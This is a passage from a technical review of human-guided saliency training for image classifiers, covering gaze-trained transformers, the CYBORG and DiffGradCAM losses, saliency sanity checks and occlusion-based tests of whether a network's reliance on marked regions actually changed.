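Agreement rose for every photograph and every category of image. The gain was largest where the human observers disagreed most about where to look (the correlation between gain and observer agreement was −0.55). Knights attributes this to the original network already doing better on photographs with an obvious subject, which left less room for improvement. Another explanation is that when people disagree, their combined map is broad and close to the average map, so learning the average helps most.

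Knights argues against a special benefit for ambiguous photographs, noting that the normalised gain was positive at every level of observer agreement. But the normalised gain is the ordinary gain divided by a positive number, so it is positive whenever the ordinary gain is. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know whether the normalised gain also falls as observers agree more.

### Three human habits

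Knights also tested whether the network had acquired three habits of human attention. People look more at living things than at other objects, look more at small objects than at large ones, and concentrate on a few places. The first two rows of the table give the difference in attention per unit of area.

| | Original | Shuffled | Tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living minus non-living | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
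| Small minus large objects | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Entropy of the map (bits) | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |

Tuning closed 14% of the gap between the model and people in attention to living things, 43% in attention to small objects and 10% in how concentrated attention was. Tuning on the shuffled maps produced about half of the change for living things, 40% for small objects and 30% for concentration. Before tuning, the model's map was as concentrated as an even spread over 87% of the image. Tuning reduced that area to 85%, compared with 65% for the human maps.

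The extra preference for living things is less certain than the tests suggest. Knights compared the networks by their attention to living things, which rose from 0.33 to 0.36, but attention to non-living objects also rose, from 0.30 to 0.33. Most of the change was therefore a shift in attention from the background to both kinds of object.

Copying the human maps would also reverse the network's size preference, though Knights considers the reversal the best evidence that the network did more than copy them. Attention per unit of area is a simple average, so blending two maps blends their preferences in the same proportions. A blend of 81% original map and 19% human map would have no size preference, and any larger share of the human map would make the blend favour small objects.

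### Accuracy and a failed repeat

Tuning had little effect on accuracy. Knights reports Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit equal accuracy than a difference in accuracy. They were 222 on ImageNet, 243 on corrupted ImageNet images and 89 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The evidence is strong, but the result is unsurprising because the first term of the loss penalises any change in the final class token, and the fixed classification head predicts from that token alone.

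The same approach failed on a ResNet-50. Knights trained its Grad-CAM maps and let only the last block of layers change.

| ResNet-50 | Pearson | NSS | AUC-Judd | SIM | KL | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 80.3% |
| Tuned | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.86 | 68.7% |

A fault in the training is a likelier explanation for the ResNet's results than the one Knights gives, which is that transformers may be uniquely suited to this training because their attention is separate from the rest of the network. The ResNet's loss rose during training. With λ at 0.01, it started at 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.009, because the class-token term (here, the pooled features) starts at zero. After training it was at least 0.01 × 1.86, or about 0.019, assuming that the loss and the evaluation computed KL in the same way. Convolutional networks can learn from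 human maps, since Fel and colleagues harmonized a ResNet50 and improved both its agreement with people and its accuracy.

### One run, scored on the map it trained

The experiment provides no evidence about whether human fixations make independent runs more consistent, because Knights doesn't report repeating the training with another seed. The error bars show only variation between photographs. Both networks started from the same weights and trained with a low learning rate, which probably limits variation between runs.

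Knights scored the same rollout map that the loss trained. Other gaze-trained transformers with larger reported gains were also scored on the maps their losses trained. In *Gaze-VLM* (2025), the share of the ten most-attended patches that fell where people looked rose from 42% to 68%. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a similar measure rose from 19% to 51%. As with CYBORG's maps, these gains on new images don't show that the models' decisions changed too.

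A patch contributes its attention weight times its value, so attention weights can change without affecting a decision. A patch with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 6 contributes 1.2. If training doubles the weight and halves the value, the contribution is still 1.2, but the patch looks twice as important in the map. This could have happened in Knights's network, whose 28 million trainable parameters match the total size of the query, key, value and output matrices, so the values were free to change too. Such changes would satisfy both terms of the loss, which reward a new map and an unchanged class token.

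Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is in general. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, says that many different sets of attention weights would usually produce the same decision. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends attention as an explanation, but only after converting the weights into "efficient attention", a form in which replacing one set with another changes the predictions. Rollout doesn't use that conversion. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout tracked the effect of blanking out inputs better than raw attention did, but they tested language models. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that rollout still has no theoretical justification.

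Rollout also locates objects poorly in the type of transformer that Knights used. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 saliency methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The brightest point of the rollout map fell inside the box around the object 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point and 93% for Grad-CAM. Yet rollout's maps changed less than any other method's when they altered the image slightly. A broad map that barely responds to the image would behave this way and also inflate consistency across runs.

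As with the guided face detectors, input gradients or occlusion maps would be a better test, because the loss didn't train them directly.

### Human-like attention without human maps

Some transformers develop attention that resembles human gaze without being trained on gaze data. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 networks on ImageNet, half with class labels and half with DINO, six per method at each of three depths. DINO trains a network without labels to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. The team then compared the brightest point of each attention head's map with the gaze of 104 people watching a 77-second video.

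The best attention heads in the 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to typical adult gaze as the adults were to one another (p = 0.10 for the difference). Label-trained networks of every depth were much further away. The result held for drama clips with different viewers, but it was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films.

Only a small part of each network shows this resemblance. For the statistical comparison, Yamamoto and colleagues used human gaze to pick the top five of a 12-layer network's 72 heads. When they grouped 144 heads from the most human-like layers, only 24 resembled human gaze, mainly by focusing on faces. Another 92 covered whole figures, and 28 attended to the background. The face heads focused on faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults. Rollout would average all these heads together and probably hide much of the resemblance.

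DINO may also make maps more consistent across runs, because the grouped heads came from 12 separately trained networks and still fell into three clear types. This is only a hint, since Yamamoto and colleagues don't report how similar two networks' maps are for the same image.

An attention map can also agree closely with human gaze while giving little information about where a network is looking. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to write captions and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. The two that generated text with an LSTM, an older kind of language network, reached 81% to 89% of the agreement between two people. But their attention was almost uniform, equivalent to an even spread over 195 of 196 patches, whereas human gaze covered about 18 to 26. The team measured agreement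 with rank correlation, which depends only on how the patches are ordered by attention, so tiny differences in a nearly flat map were enough for a high score. The two networks with transformer decoders had more focused maps but reached only 47% to 74%.

DINO's attention may be useful for classification even where it differs from human gaze. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026), DINO's attention was better than UNISAL, a network trained to predict human fixations, at selecting which parts of an image to process. DINO's attention also used more of the image, which could explain some of its advantage.

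DINO is a promising alternative if the goal is to find human-like attention somewhere in a network, since it needs gaze data only to identify the human-like heads. It is less useful for explaining a classifier's decision, because a classifier built on DINO can also use all the other heads. Choosing DINO's best heads on separate images and then scoring them on the SALICON photographs would show whether they match human attention better than Knights's tuned network does.

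## Whether the improved map still shows what the network uses

Human-guided training acts on the saliency map itself, so only other saliency methods or changes to the image can show whether the network's decisions now depend on the regions people marked. Researchers have run few such checks on human-guided networks. Some found a change in what the network relies on, while others found that the map's improvement disappeared when they used another saliency method.

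### Two saliency methods, two rankings

Even without human guidance, the choice of saliency method can change which network looks most stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the data, then fine-tuned the whole network. They compared each network's maps after pass 8 with its maps after pass 19, when all three had an AUC above 0.99. To rule out changes caused by corrected mistakes, they used only the 2,430 test images that every network classified correctly at both stages.

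The table shows the overlap between the two stages, measured as the area both maps highlight divided by the area at least one highlights.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network when measured with LayerCAM, but DenseNet is the most stable when measured with Grad-CAM++. Both methods are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives the whole feature map one weight. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that InceptionV3's parallel branches can change separately during fine-tuning, which would leave local patterns intact but alter how they combine.

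The formulas suggest a more specific reason. Grad-CAM++ gives fainter feature maps relatively more weight than LayerCAM does. InceptionV3's last feature maps go straight into global average pooling, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map. LayerCAM therefore weights each feature map by its class weight w, if w is positive. The usual version of Grad-CAM++ weights it by w / (2 + c), where c is the feature map's contribution to the class score. Suppose two feature maps both have a class weight of 2 and contribute 8 and 0.5 to the score. LayerCAM weights them equally, so the fainter one supplies about 6% of the saliency map's total brightness. Grad-CAM++ weights them by 0.2 and 0.8, so the fainter one supplies 20%. If fine-tuning moved only the pattern in the fainter feature map, the Grad-CAM++ map would change about three times as much as the LayerCAM map.

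The averages exaggerate the reversal, though, because Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight. Tuberculosis accounts for 53% of each average but only 4% of the test images. In their significance tests, which appear to leave out this weighting, InceptionV3 leads by only 0.019 under LayerCAM, a difference they call negligible, and DenseNet leads by 0.127 under Grad-CAM++. Of the five classes, only pneumonia has a different leader under each method. The saliency method still matters a great deal for some images. On COVID-19 scans, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

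Which network has the most stable maps also depends on the similarity measure. ResNet has the highest Pearson correlation under both methods (0.403 and 0.506) but the lowest overlap. InceptionV3 has the lowest correlation under LayerCAM, 0.220. Its high overlap may only mean that its maps are broad, since two unrelated masks that each covered 87% of the image would overlap by about 0.77. InceptionV3's classification also improved the most during fine-tuning. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965.

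The study compares two stages of training rather than independent runs, so it doesn't show which architecture is most consistent across seeds. Some change in the maps is expected, because fine-tuning is supposed to change what a network has learned. But comparisons across seeds can also depend on the saliency method. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that ResNet152 was far more consistent than DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM but not with LIME.

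Elangovan and Ting argue that nobody should call a network's explanations stable in general after testing one saliency method. They answer three objections:

- **One well-chosen method is enough.** They reply that researchers have no agreed way to match a method to a network.
- **Changes in the map don't matter if the predictions stay accurate.** They reply that clinicians and regulators also want explanations they can trust.
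- **Different methods measure different things, so disagreement is normal.** They largely agree, and see this as a reason to report several methods.

The first objection is partly right, because CAM measures exactly how much each cell of the last layer contributes to the class score. A claim about that contribution alone needs no second method, and Elangovan and Ting would accept it, but a claim about what the network relies on does need one.

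They recommend using at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. That rule isn't strict enough for human-guided networks. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ would satisfy it, but both are computed from the last convolutional layer, which the CYBORG loss trains. Training could therefore make both maps look more like human attention without changing the decision.

### How a map can move without changing a prediction

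A network with two classes turns its scores y₁ and y₂ into a probability for the first class:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(y₁ − y₂))

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) use this formula in *DiffGradCAM* to show that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 101.5 and 100.5.

The CYBORG loss doesn't include the other class's CAM, so a network can match the human map while basing its decision on a cell that nobody marked, as in the earlier four-cell example. Training can cause this by changing only the last layer's weights. Suppose people marked cell 1, and a network has two feature maps, one with a value of 1 in cell 1 and the other with a value of 1 in cell 4, with zeros elsewhere. The table shows what happens if training adds 6 to both classes' weights for the first feature map and subtracts 4 from both classes'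 weights for the second.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the correct class | 0, 4 | 6, 0 |
| Weights for the other class | 0, 0 | 6, −4 |
| CAM for the correct class | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Difference between the two CAMs | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| Map penalty (mean squared error) | 0.5 | 0 |

On any image, the change shifts both scores by the same amount, so the network's predictions stay the same. Yet the highlight has moved from cell 4 to cell 1, and the map penalty has dropped to zero. In practice, training changes the other layers too, so this example shows that the loss permits this result but not that it usually happens.

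In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland and colleagues propose a map that closes this loophole:

difference map = rescale(CAM for the correct class − CAM for the other class)

The subtraction comes before the rescaling, so anything training adds to both classes cancels out. In the example, the difference map highlights cell 4 before and after the change.

They also propose three new losses. Difference Salience compares the difference map with the human map. Per-class Salience keeps the CYBORG comparison and adds a second one, which pushes the other class's CAM towards the inverted human map. Contrast Salience instead pushes the other class's CAM towards the inverse of the correct class's CAM, which lets the network depart more freely from the human map. The next table shows each loss applied to the "after" network.

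| Loss | Rescaled map | Target | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYBORG | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Difference Salience | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Per-class Salience, added term | 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.68 |
| Contrast Salience, added term | 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.68 |

All three new losses penalise the network that the CYBORG loss does not. Piland and colleagues trained ten DenseNets with each loss on each task, using the CYBORG loss as the baseline. The table shows mean AUC and one standard deviation.

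| Loss | X-rays | Irises | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.866 ± 0.005 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.602 ± 0.029 |
| Difference Salience | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.770 ± 0.097 | 0.651 ± 0.041 |
| Per-class Salience | 0.856 ± 0.003 | 0.752 ± 0.103 | 0.651 ± 0.023 |
| Contrast Salience | 0.855 ± 0.002 | 0.790 ± 0.089 | 0.609 ± 0.029 |

On faces, Difference Salience and Per-class Salience beat the baseline by three to four times the standard error. The gain came from the four StyleGAN generators, one of which also supplied training images. On the other two generators, neither loss improved on the baseline. On X-rays, all three losses were slightly but reliably worse than the baseline. On irises, Contrast Salience beat the baseline by 0.004. It did better on each of the seven kinds of spoof, but the gains were much smaller than the variation between runs.

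Closing the loophole therefore didn't reliably make the networks more accurate. That doesn't count against the difference map as an explanation, because a network can be accurate while relying on regions that nobody marked. But the study reports no test of whether the networks' decisions came to rely more on the marked regions.

Training on the difference map also makes it less useful as a check on what the network uses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. The difference map shares two weaknesses with the CAMs that CYBORG trains. Rescaling can hide how little the marked cells contribute, and each cell draws on a wide patch of the image.

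An experiment in *DiffGradCAM* shows that whether a target was sensible can't be judged from the network's accuracy. Piland and colleagues trained DenseNets to tell real irises from six kinds of abnormal or fake ones, five with human maps and five with a meaningless target that marked only the edges of the image. The edge-guided networks did no worse than the human-guided ones, scoring 0.977 against 0.972. The experiment had no ordinary baseline, so it can't show whether either target helped.

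In the example images, Grad-CAM highlighted the edges the network had learned to mark, while the difference versions highlighted plausible parts of the iris. To extend the method to many classes, Piland and colleagues subtract the average score of all the other classes from a class's score. They then fine-tuned four ImageNet networks on the edge target. For three of them, this version of the map was harder to distort, changing 55% to 84% less than Grad-CAM did. For the fourth, ConvNeXt, it changed slightly more.

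### What the 2018 sanity checks test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests of whether a saliency method depends on the network. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that gives much the same map in either test can't be explaining what the network learned.

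Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of input gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the map's values, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the outline to the method's last step, which multiplies the averaged gradient by the input. Without that step, the SSIM between the maps before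 and after randomisation was roughly half as high. In a text classifier, the maps changed after randomisation with or without the multiplication, so a method that does poorly on images may do better on text.

The task can also affect whether a method passes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A useful method should highlight a different object for each network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. The paper still accepts that a map must depend on the network it explains.

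These checks are only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM depends on the network's weights, but those weights can be trained with a loss that favors a chosen map. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that networks can produce misleading Grad-CAM maps with little drop in accuracy while still relying on much the same parts of the image.

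The 2018 results also add to the evidence that SSIM, and therefore S_stability, can overstate how similar Grad-CAM maps are. As Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an ImageNet network, Grad-CAM's maps were among the most similar to the originals by SSIM.

Researchers could easily adapt the label test to human-guided training by training a network on the usual human maps but shuffling the class labels. If its saliency maps resembled the human maps as closely as they do with correct labels, the resemblance would not be evidence that a network had learned to classify from the marked regions. No study of human-guided training seems to have reported this test.

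### Held-out saliency methods

A held-out saliency method is one that the training loss didn't use. It works like a held-out test set, because an improvement that also appears in its maps is less likely to come from a loophole in the loss. Input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion are held-out methods for CYBORG networks, but Grad-CAM isn't.

Held-out methods also have to be applied to the right quantity. In the last-layer example, the change makes the correct class's score depend on cell 1, so even occlusion would highlight cell 1 if it measured only that score. It would still highlight cell 4 if it measured the difference between the scores or the final probability.

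Viviano and colleagues provide the most direct test of this kind. GradMask trains input gradients, so integrated gradients and occlusion are held out. ActDiff trains the network's internal features rather than a saliency map, so all three methods are held out. The table shows the average overlap between the most important pixels and the mask over ten runs, for the two tasks with deliberate shortcuts.

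| Task and training | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, ordinary | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Heart, GradMask | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heart, ActDiff | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Pneumonia, ordinary | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia, GradMask | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Pneumonia, ActDiff | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

On the heart task, GradMask's gain appeared with all three methods, although it was about half as large with occlusion. This is good evidence that the networks relied more on the area inside the mask. Because the mask was a fixed circle, the result isn't evidence about human attention.

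On the pneumonia scans, whose masks did mark the relevant regions, GradMask's gain was smaller with integrated gradients than with input gradients, and it disappeared with occlusion. Occlusion is the harder test because, unlike integrated gradients, it doesn't use gradients, which the loss had trained. Anyone who looked only at input gradients would have concluded that guidance had moved the network's attention towards the signs of pneumonia.

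On pneumonia, ActDiff's maps overlapped less with the masks than maps from ordinary training did, under all three saliency methods. The weak link between better maps and better accuracy therefore wasn't limited to input gradients.

The neural harmonizer's gain also did not appear in attention rollout, a held-out method, but rollout is a weak guide to what a transformer uses. A check on a guided network should use several held-out methods, because no single one is best for every network. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of saliency methods carry over only weakly from one architecture to another. Grad-CAM's lead in their benchmark also depended largely on scoring maps against boxes. When they used exact outlines and measured the share of each map that fell inside, VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five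 of eight networks.

Such methods can detect when a network uses the wrong evidence, at least when the shortcut is simple. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The maps closely matched a reference based on the network's response to the background alone, with SSIMs between 0.78 and 0.98. But when people used the maps to judge whether a network was reliable, their ratings varied widely, so a map that shows a shortcut may not lead viewers to reject the network.

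### Removing or replacing parts of the image

Changing the image tests the network's reliance on a region more directly. Researchers could cover the region people marked, then an unmarked region of the same size, and measure how much the difference between the class scores falls each time. They would do this for a human-guided network and an ordinary one, using the same images. If guidance has changed what the network uses, covering the marked region should reduce the difference more, relative to covering the unmarked region, in the guided network than in the ordinary one.

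This test would expose the last-layer loophole. Both before and after the weights change, covering cell 1 leaves the difference between the scores at 1, and covering cell 4 reduces it to 0. The test would therefore correctly show that the network's reliance on these cells did not change, even though the saliency map did.

Crum and colleagues blurred the regions that each network's own map highlighted, which tests whether the map is faithful. To test whether guidance made the network depend more on the regions people marked, a study should blur those regions instead. No CYBORG study seems to have done this.

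*DiffGradCAM* leaves out removal tests, arguing that they measure how a network responds to altered images, whereas the study concerns maps that training has manipulated. That is reasonable for comparing how easily different maps can be distorted. But a network's response to altered images is the relevant evidence for whether what it relies on has changed along with its map.

Covered regions can confuse a network simply because they look unnatural. ROAD reduces this problem by filling the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used ROAD to test adversarial training with an added smoothing layer, a method that involves no human maps. Adversarial training alone made the maps more stable when noise was added to the images, but less stable relative to the network's output, so a map could change a lot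 when the class scores hardly changed. The smoothing layer reduced this instability without making the maps less faithful, as measured by ROAD. In a separate study, 65 people rated the smoothed maps as more trustworthy, but such ratings can't replace a test like ROAD, because people can't tell from a map whether the network used the highlighted pixels.

Another remedy is to replace the background with a realistic one. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) did this in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, using Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures. In the training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, but in the test images both kinds are equally likely to appear on either. A network that relies on the background will do well in training but misclassify many test birds.

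Rao and colleagues guided their networks with boxes that people had drawn around the birds. Their preferred loss rewards the network for increasing this share:

share inside the box = positive importance inside the box / all positive importance

The loss doesn't require the network to highlight the whole box, so the network can ignore any background inside it. With boxes for only a small number of training images, the guided networks classified birds on unfamiliar backgrounds better than unguided ones did. Changing only the map would have left every prediction the same, so this gain is some of the clearest evidence that guidance can change what a network relies on. But a box shows only where the bird is, so the experiment doesn't show whether finer human maps, such as clicks or eye movements, would change what the network relies on any further.
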